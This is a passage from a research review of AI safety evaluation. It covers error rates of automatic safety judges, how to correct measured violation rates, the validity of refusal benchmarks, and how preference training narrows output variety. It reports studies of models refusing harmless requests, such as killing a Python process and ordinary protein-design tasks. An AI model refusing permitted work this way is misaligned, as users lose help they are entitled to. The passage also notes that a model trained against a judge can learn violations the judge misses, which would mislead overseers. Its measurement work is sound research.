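Other validation studies also favor judges. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. Kappa was 0.64 between the judge and the annotators, close to the 0.67 among the annotators. The judge's kappa rose to 0.67 when partial agreement was counted for near misses, such as "unsafe" instead of "ambiguous". These values are not directly comparable with the 0.81 for two labels because *IndicSafe* used four.

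*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two prompted judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3. Three people checked 80 samples, each scored from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, or 1,600 scores in all. The judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, both on the exact score and on whether something was unsafe. But the 20 scores for each sample are not independent. Most outputs in the full study also had low severity scores, so if the 80 samples were similar, exact agreement would have been fairly easy to achieve.

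These studies give good reason to use automatic judges when there are too many answers for people to label, but they don't show that a judge will produce the same violation rate as people. When human raters disagree, their mistakes may go in both directions and partly cancel out in an average. A judge can have the same kappa as human raters and still consistently raise the rate, because kappa does not distinguish false alarms from missed violations.

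#### When nearly every answer is safe

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. In the test of six judges, Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each answer into five languages and checked whether a judge's verdict stayed the same. They measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can compare more than two sets of labels. On regulated advice, the safety labels from one judge, Cohere's Command-A, matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. When nearly every label is the same, chance produces high agreement, so a few mismatches can greatly reduce alpha or kappa.

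The same thing can happen between two stages of training. Suppose the judge in the audio study kept the error rates in the table above. Its kappa would be 0.85 for a model that violated the rule in 50% of its answers, but only 0.38 for a model that did so in 5%. A lower kappa after safety training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge has become less accurate. Estimating how the judge's mistakes affect a measured violation rate requires knowing how often it flags acceptable answers and how often it misses violations.

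### The effect on a before-and-after comparison

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of true violations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe answers that it flags. If the true violation rate is p, the measured rate will on average be

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

For a test with one answer per prompt, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that adds the violations the judge catches to the safe answers it wrongly flags. As a model becomes safer, there are fewer violations to catch but more safe answers that the judge could flag by mistake.

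In the sample from Lin and colleagues, the judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers (s = 98.4%) and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (f = 13.7%). Suppose training reduced a model's true violation rate from 50% to 5%. For 1,000 answers at each stage, a judge with these error rates would give the following results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 500 | 50 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge flags | 492 | 49 |
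| Safe answers that the judge flags | 68 | 130 |
| **Measured violation rate** | 56% | 18% |
| Share of flagged answers that are violations | 88% | 27% |

The true rate fell by 90%, but the measured rate fell by only 68%. After training, nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms. Even a model that never broke the rule would have a measured violation rate of 13.7%, so scores from this judge would overstate the violation rate of any very safe model.

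A judge that made the opposite error, missing 30% of violations but never flagging a safe answer, would report a fall from 50% to 5% as a fall from 35% to 3.5%. That preserves the 90% reduction but makes both models look safer than they are. Two judges can therefore be equally good at detecting improvement but differ widely in how much remaining risk they report.

If s and f are the same at both stages, the change in the measured rate is

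m_before − m_after = (s − f) × (p_before − p_after)

For the judge in the example, s − f is 0.847, so the measured fall is about 85% of the true fall in percentage points. Such a judge would understate an improvement but would not, on average, make safety appear to worsen. Lin and colleagues conclude that their safety method probably works better than their scores suggest. This follows if the judge made the same errors with and without the method, but their table combines both conditions, so it can't be used to check whether the errors were the same.

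### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true violation rate:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. It requires s to be greater than f. In the example, the correction changes the measured 17.9% after training to (0.179 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or 5%, the true rate.

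The accuracy of the corrected rates depends on the estimates of s and f. With 314 safe answers in the human-labeled sample, the estimated false-positive rate of 13.7% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 18%. Across that interval, the corrected rate after training ranges from 0% to about 9%, while the corrected rate before training ranges from 47% to 52%. The correction is therefore least precise for the models with the lowest violation rates.

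A judge's error rates from one study may also be wrong for another. Latif and colleagues used the same SORRY-Bench judge on text models. If its error rates were the same as in the audio study, correcting for them would change GPT-5.5's rate from 17.0% to 3.9%, close to Haiku's 3.4%. But it would change Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate from 13.1% to slightly below zero, which is impossible. Chance could account for this, or the judge may make fewer false alarms on that model.

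A developer can have people label some answers from each checkpoint and estimate s and f separately for the two stages, instead of borrowing error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system it scores. The sample has to be fairly large. A random sample of 300 answers from a model with a 5% violation rate would contain only about 15 violations, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

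### Whether errors are equal at both stages

Using a single correction for both checkpoints assumes that training did not change s, the share of violations the judge catches, or f, the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If either changed, the comparison can be wrong even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true violation rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of violations and flags 16% of safe answers from the first system, compared with 90% and 30% from the second.

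Training could produce a similar difference by changing how a model refuses. A model might break the rule in 10% of its answers both before and after preference training. Before training, its refusals are short, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe answers. After training, the model explains its refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 14%. If the judge correctly flags 98% of violations at both stages, the measured violation rate would rise from 14.3% to 22.4%, even though the true rate stayed at 10%.

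*BeaverTails*, a collection of human safety labels from Peking University's PKU-Alignment Team, provides some direct evidence that agreement varies between models. The team gave four models 140 harmful prompts each, and a trained classifier, GPT-4 and human annotators judged the answers. Agreement was high overall, and GPT-4 agreed with the annotators more closely than the classifier did. But the judges disagreed more about Alpaca-7B and Alpaca-13B, which had little safety training, than about the safer Vicuna-7B and gpt-3.5-turbo.

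This does not prove that the judges' sensitivity or false-positive rates differed between models. If a judge often misses violations but rarely flags safe answers, it will disagree with people more about a model with many violations, even if both error rates stay constant. The judge in the audio study would show the opposite pattern. It would disagree with people on 8% of answers at a true violation rate of 50%, and on 13% at a rate of 5%. The BeaverTails result does show that agreement measured on a safety-trained model is a poor guide to agreement on an earlier version.

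#### Incoherent answers

Models that produce unusable text give stronger evidence that automatic judges make more errors on some models than on others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice science questions, and some of these models then answered harmful requests with a single character too. Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these replies unsafe, though a single character could hardly help anyone carry out the request. The measured rate of harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and at least part of that increase probably came from the judge's errors.

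SORRY-Bench's judge seems to make fewer errors of this kind. When a variant of Lin and colleagues' method reduced Qwen2-Audio's output to meaningless text, the measured violation rate was 2% or less on all four of their tests. Latif and colleagues found that useless text could be scored as safe or unsafe when OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint produced it at a very high temperature. On SORRY-Bench, the benchmark's judge found no violations, while Haiku labeled 5.7% of the answers unsafe. On AILuminate, the violation rate measured with Llama Guard 2 rose from 1.4% at low temperatures to 7.5% at the very high one.

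Mislabeling incoherent answers as violations matters most when the "before" model is a base model. If the judge flags that model's rambling answers, the starting violation rate will be too high and the improvement will look larger than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, alongside safety scores. Unusually high perplexity suggests that the answers may be incoherent and that the judge's labels need checking.

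SFT and preference-trained checkpoints both usually write coherent answers, so this problem should affect comparisons between them less. Differences in style and length can still affect scores. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one using fixed rules and the other GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a violation but rarely made that mistake with other models. Latif and colleagues showed their judges only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any answer longer than 6,000, so the judges could miss harmful content in the middle.

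During OLMo 3's DPO stage, SORRY-Bench's judge recorded a larger rise than Haiku did. This could also be partly because the model added more explanations after its refusals, but Latif and colleagues did not compare any of their labels with human labels.

#### Training against the judge

A judge's sensitivity may also fall if developers use the judge during training. The model learns to avoid the violations that the judge detects, so those that remain are more likely to be ones it misses. The measured rate can then fall faster than the true rate. This could have affected the Anthropic and Llama 2 scores that came from models used in training.

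Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B to be safer, using Claude Opus 4.8 both to provide the training reward and to judge the final test. The violation rate on that test fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. In a separate check, Opus graded saved answers five times each and gave the same verdict every time in 98.7% of cases. Random grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the check cannot detect violations that Opus consistently misses. Finding those would require human labels for answers from the model before and after retraining, including answers that Opus labeled safe.

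## What refusal benchmarks measure

Even with a perfect scorer, a refusal benchmark can mislead if its score depends on something other than what readers think it measures. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical ability, and the test is valid if differences in that attribute produce the differences in scores. A mathematics exam full of long word problems is less valid because some students lose marks for reading slowly. It is uncertain whether a refusal benchmark's score reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, and whether a model with more of that tendency is more harmless.

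### One score for several behaviors

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of those four, the average model passed 92% to 94% of items, so these datasets barely distinguish current models, though they may still distinguish weaker ones. Scores this high also leave little room for preference training to show an improvement, as with OLMo 3, whose violation rate was already low after SFT.

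Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 67%, left enough variation for closer study. Stewart and colleagues analyzed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests. Two language models had scored every answer, and an answer passed only if both gave it the top score.

Their first test was whether one underlying ability could explain which models passed which requests. In a basic version of the analysis, the probability that model i passes request j is

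P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j · (θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's refusal ability, b_j is the difficulty of the request, and a_j is how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. If refusing harmful requests is a single tendency, one value of θ per model should predict the results well, even though some requests are harder than others. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest and checked the predictions. The best version with one ability gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. Three abilities per model raised this to about 77%: one for direct requests, one for requests with a longer context and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

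The copyright requests explain much of the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized that text in training, which has little to do with recognizing harm. Without those requests, modeling separate abilities for direct and contextual requests raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. The audit is therefore strong evidence against mixing copyright with other harms, but weaker evidence that refusing the other requests involves more than one ability.

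The second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured a single tendency, two models with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given request, whoever made them. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic models matched on overall refusal ability differed on 13 requests. When the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one difference remained. This is consistent with the total score mixing several behaviors. But the matching used the same requests as the comparison, so it could also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

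A change in the total score can therefore come from one kind of request. Suppose training stopped a model from reproducing copyrighted text on 40 of the 100 copyright requests and changed nothing else. Its HarmBench score would rise by 10 points, but the model would be just as likely as before to help with a chemical weapon.

### Why the tests need harmless requests

A model can avoid violations by refusing everything, so *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) combines unsafe questions with safe ones that resemble them. Some of the safe questions use a word with two meanings, while others mention violence in a video game or ask about a historical atrocity. The unsafe questions are small edits of the safe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

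The researchers labeled the answers by hand. Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions with Meta's original system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and 14% without it. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. An early Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it complied with some of the most unsafe ones. A safety instruction made that model more cautious and raised its full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models react too strongly to particular words, as Meta's testers had seen with "bomb".

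*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, including about 1,000 that are difficult even for strong models. It also has 600 truly harmful prompts, which expose models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues plot the two refusal rates against each other, and the best models refuse many harmful prompts and few harmless ones. These outside results matched Meta's report that Llama 3 refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. Anthropic had also reported fewer false refusals for Claude 3, but its rate on *OR-Bench* was still higher than other models'.

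### Youden's J

Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines the two rates:

J = (refusal rate on harmful requests) − (refusal rate on harmless requests)

A model scores 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses every request or none.

Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, so the difference, J, is 0.59. A second model refuses 90% and 2%, so its J is 0.88. The second model is much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, although a benchmark with only harmful requests would rank it lower. However, it would fail to refuse 100 out of 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 10 for the first model. J gives equal weight to both kinds of error, which is hard to justify if the harmful requests concern biological weapons. Reporting both rates alongside J lets readers apply their own weights.

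Including harmless requests changes the picture of Tülu 3, whose safety average fell during DPO. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent the 8-billion-parameter model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes at each stage:

| | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful requests | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| False refusal rate | 45% | 17% | 16% |
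| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The four-point fall in refusals of harmful requests could be chance, but the 28-point fall in false refusals is far too large for that. On these requests, DPO mainly taught the model to stop refusing harmless ones, which supports the suspicion that its XSTest score improved for the same reason. The result does not contradict the large declines that Lambert and colleagues measured on jailbreak prompts, because the requests here were plain ones.

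Zhang and colleagues also disguised the requests to make the text harder to recognize. Over all of Tülu 3's training after SFT, refusals of the harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. False refusals fell from 79% to 48%, so J rose from 0.20 to 0.46. An evaluation of this attack that used only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

### Rankings by refusal rate

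Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether the models that refuse most are also the best at deciding what to refuse. Their benchmark has 47 sets of three requests about computational protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. The researchers sent each request five times to 19 models available in May 2026. These are the results for seven of them, with J calculated from the human proteins and the most dangerous targets:

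| Model | All requests refused | Human proteins refused | Most dangerous targets refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
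| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but ranked thirteenth by J, because it refused nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Refusal rates can also mislead when comparing versions of a model over time. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate was 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's, but Opus 4.5 already refused every request about the most dangerous targets. Most of the increase came from requests about human proteins.

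J also depends on which requests count as harmful. RefusalBench's requests about dangerous targets have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them is correct only under a fairly strict policy. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful. When those prompts are used as the harmful set, J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and falls from 0.38 to 0.06 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini refused open requests for harm but answered most of the ambiguous ones, a difference that a single value of J doesn't show.

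Some of these refusals may not have come from the models. On the control prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models was returned as a content filter block. A refusal rate measured through a company's interface covers the whole service, including any filters, so a change between versions is poor evidence about preference training.

### Differences between models and trade-offs within one

If refusing harmless requests were simply the price of safety, models with more false refusals should have fewer violations. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the false refusal rate and the rate of harmful compliance (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

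| Model | False refusal rate | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata, a model built for Hindi, did badly on both, so a high false refusal rate does not guarantee safety. The correlation across the 21 models is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.46 to 0.41, and it depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation is about −0.40 (p ≈ 0.08), which suggests a possible trade-off. *OR-Bench* had earlier found that, among 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

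Even if refusals of harmful and harmless requests had a true correlation of zero across models, there could still be a trade-off within one model. One can think of a model as estimating how risky a request is and refusing it above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, so it answers fewer harmful requests but wrongly refuses more harmless ones. Improving the estimate can reduce both errors. Models from different developers differ in both threshold and estimate quality, so a comparison between them can show no pattern even if changing any one model's threshold would involve a trade-off.

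López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, observed such a trade-off while training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. After SFT on example refusals, the model's average violation rate on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the share of safe XSTest questions it refused rose from 2% to 74%. The violation rate alone would make the training look highly successful.

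Adding harmless examples made the trade-off much less severe but did not eliminate it. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless political requests, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. On new pairs of requests, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. J rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Touvron and colleagues had also seen false refusals rise as they added safety data to Llama 2's training.

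### Errors that make a model look safer

Faults in an evaluation can also raise the refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects they found while evaluating disguised requests. Six made the models look safer than they were. For example, the judge counted an answer as a refusal if it merely quoted the disguised text back, and a check meant to remove such cases was documented but never ran. For the first few weeks, the researchers also measured refusals of disguised requests only, so they could not compare them with refusals of plain ones. Another of the six, common in attack benchmarks, was the lack of harmless requests. Without them, a model that refuses everything in disguise seems to recognize harm. Only one defect made the models look less safe than they were. A second judge labeled 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless requests as successful attacks. The other five defects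 affected a separate attempt to study the models' internal workings or left gaps in the records.

Half of the defects favored the models, including six of the seven that changed a safety score. This is one team's count, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. One plausible reason for the direction is that a broken attack test usually shows no successful attacks, which looks like good news and gives researchers little reason to search for a fault. A control set of harmless requests exposes many such faults, because a 99% refusal rate on harmless requests means the evaluation is measuring something other than recognition of harm.

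### What refusal benchmarks do well

Refusal benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap to run and anyone with access to a model can repeat them. Weidener and colleagues collected only 75 answers per model, five for each of the 15 control prompts, and found large differences in how often models refused openly harmful requests. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts, while seven other models refused every time. That gap is too wide for any plausible change of judge or wording to close.

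Refusals are also relatively easy to score. On 150 of RefusalBench's answers, a simple phrase search agreed with a panel of three language models 97.3% of the time about whether the model had refused. Different benchmarks can also give consistent results. OR-Bench's harmful prompts and AdvBench, an older collection, ranked models almost identically by refusals (a rank correlation of 0.991). This agreement is evidence that both tests reliably measure the same thing, but not that they measure harmlessness, because two tests would also agree if both rewarded models for refusing too much.

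A refusal benchmark is useful for checking whether a model has any working safety training, or whether an update has accidentally removed it. It is much less useful for choosing between two models that both refuse nearly all harmful requests.

### Scoring safe partial answers

A yes-or-no refusal label hides differences among answers that are not refusals. In RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of requests about the most dangerous targets but gave partial, hedged answers to another 64%. Some of those answers may have been safe overviews, and others may have been useful instructions with a warning attached. Refusals also differ from one another. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 models, recorded separately whether a model that declined a request also offered a safe alternative.

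OpenAI built this distinction into training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how its earlier model o3, which had learned when to refuse, reacted to two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards the model for the content of its answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

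r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining and a safer alternative, so the model can earn a good reward without fulfilling the request.

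Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. According to an automatic grader, the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal acts. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

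The human ratings are better evidence than the automatic ones that helpfulness increased. The automatic grader used a four-point scale that gave a bare refusal the lowest score and an answer with safety information one point more, even if that answer did not help with the task. Part of the improvement of more than one point on malicious requests therefore follows from how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The grader also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, so the two models' averages could cover different prompts.

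Yuan and colleagues also rated the severity of the remaining violations, which a refusal rate does not measure. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than safety training, but severity also shifted in the same direction in the matched pair.

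A benchmark that counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure would penalize a model for safe-completion training. Scoring the content instead requires a judge that can distinguish a safe overview from usable instructions, which is harder than detecting a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges to score the 21 models. The false refusal rates from the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.990), but the harmful compliance rates were much less correlated (r = 0.356). Their verdicts differed mostly on answers with disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning, and safe-completion training is likely to produce more such answers.

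## Loss of output variety

Preference training changes both what a model's answers contain and how much they differ from one another. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

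The evidence does not fit a simple trade-off between output variety and a lower violation rate, though a safer model might be expected to vary less because safety training is supposed to remove some of its answers. Most of this evidence comes from summaries, mathematics, code and stories rather than harmful requests.

### How researchers measure variety

The usual method is to sample several answers to one request and score how much they differ. The simplest score counts distinct word sequences, usually of one to five words or tokens. Longer answers naturally repeat more sequences, so researchers often compare the count with the number expected by chance:

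EAD = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) )

Here U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams.

Embedding distance compares meanings. A separate language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

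D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of answers

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i and the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. D is 0 if all the answers have the same embedding and near 1 if they are unrelated.

A third score uses a classifier that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

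These scores can disagree. "The shop opens at nine" shares few words with "Customers can enter from 9 a.m." but means nearly the same thing, while replacing "nine" with "ten" changes only one word but contradicts the original. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the scores. Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant as evidence that the scores match human judgments well, while a later paper on OLMo 3 cites the same study as evidence that automatic scores lag behind human judgment.

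Researchers can measure variety within a request or across requests. To measure it within a request, they score the variety of a set of answers to each request and average the scores. To measure it across requests, they take one answer to each of many requests and score the variety of that set. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question would have no variety within a request but could have plenty across requests. Anthropic's early models lacked variety across requests when they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

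### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the controlled comparison that later work builds on. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and then with RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. To study instruction following, they used SFT and RLHF models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained from the same base model. To measure variety, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1.

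RLHF produced better answers than SFT, as measured by how often GPT-4 rated them above reference answers. This was true for familiar kinds of input and for new ones, such as news articles and multi-step instructions. RLHF's advantage grew most on the multi-step instructions, the hardest of the new tests. Both methods lost about the same amount of quality when moving from Reddit posts to news articles.

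For any one post, however, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. The contradiction score showed no meaningful difference. Across posts, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied. The researchers repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models, and these are some of the results:

| OPT model size | Distinct sequences within a post: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance within a post: SFT | RLHF | Embedding distance across posts: SFT | RLHF |
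|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The loss of variety among outputs for the same post is large at every model size. The loss across different posts shrinks as models get larger and is absent from the largest model, so there is much less evidence that RLHF makes a model write the same thing whatever the request.

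Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the loss of variety across posts. For each post, they sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. These summaries were as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or slightly more so. Selecting by reward was therefore not enough to cause the loss, so the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

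The main limitation is that these results cover only summaries. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the scores work poorly on long answers, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) later found a loss of variety on instructions. They sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 prompts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. Embedding distance fell from 0.32 after SFT to 0.23 after RLHF on general instructions, and from 0.46 to 0.30 on Reddit summaries.

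### Why the objective favors a few answers

The RLHF objective itself provides one explanation. For a single request, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

J = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π_SFT(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. To find the best solution, define a new distribution that multiplies each answer's SFT probability by e^(r(y)/β):

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

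The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_SFT(y)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J = β · ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term is the same for every model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best solution.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 changes the probabilities of two equally likely answers from 50% each to 88% and 12%. A gap of 0.3 would leave the lower-reward answer with about 0.2%.

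The same happens with more answers. If five equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the share of the highest-reward answer rises from 20% to 64%. The chance that two samples are the same answer rises from 20% to 47%, although the reward model scores all five almost equally.

#### Majority preferences

Slocum and colleagues examined what this means when raters disagree. Reward models usually assume that if a share p of raters prefers one answer to another, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting that difference into the formula shows that training multiplies the SFT model's odds by

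( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

By this measure, the reward gap of 0.1 in the first example means a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an 80% majority with β = 0.1. Training raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the model would give even a 55% majority's answer 88% of the time.

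Amplifying the majority can be useful if the minority's choices are mostly mistakes, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data may be noise. But an 80% majority would make a model either comply with a harmful request almost every time or refuse it almost every time, depending on which response the majority preferred, so uniform responses alone are not evidence of safety.

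GX-Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 conference paper, that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is "designed to mode collapse", meaning to concentrate on one kind of answer. According to the summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), they argue that the objective specifies a target with a single peak. Under the formula above, a second answer keeps a substantial share of the probability only if its reward is within a few multiples of β of the best answer's, or if the SFT model strongly favored it to begin with.

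#### Where the formula fails

The formula describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. It predicts that a larger β keeps a model closer to the SFT model and so preserves more of its variety. But when Kirk and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, larger values reduced the variety of summaries for a given post and generally made the summaries worse. They offer no theoretical explanation. The exponential weighting is therefore a good reason to expect some loss of variety, but it does not predict how much a particular training run will cause.

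A simpler experiment fits the formula better. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Training always favored the same side. Because each question had only two answers, they could calculate the reward and the penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples, which might explain the closer fit. Weaker penalties and longer training both made the favored side more dominant on new questions.

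The models also became worse at arguing for the other side when told to. In most failures, they could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view; they refused the instruction outright much less often. A short round of training on recognition alone restored much of this ability.

Dierking and colleagues saw the same narrowing with SFT, RLHF and DPO, so the loss is not specific to preference training. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, so a model trained on similar examples can also produce uniform outputs.

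### Variety at each stage of OLMo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety SFT and preference training each removed from the OLMo 3 models with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. The table shows each stage's average effect on embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's score:

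| Line | SFT | DPO | Final stage | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

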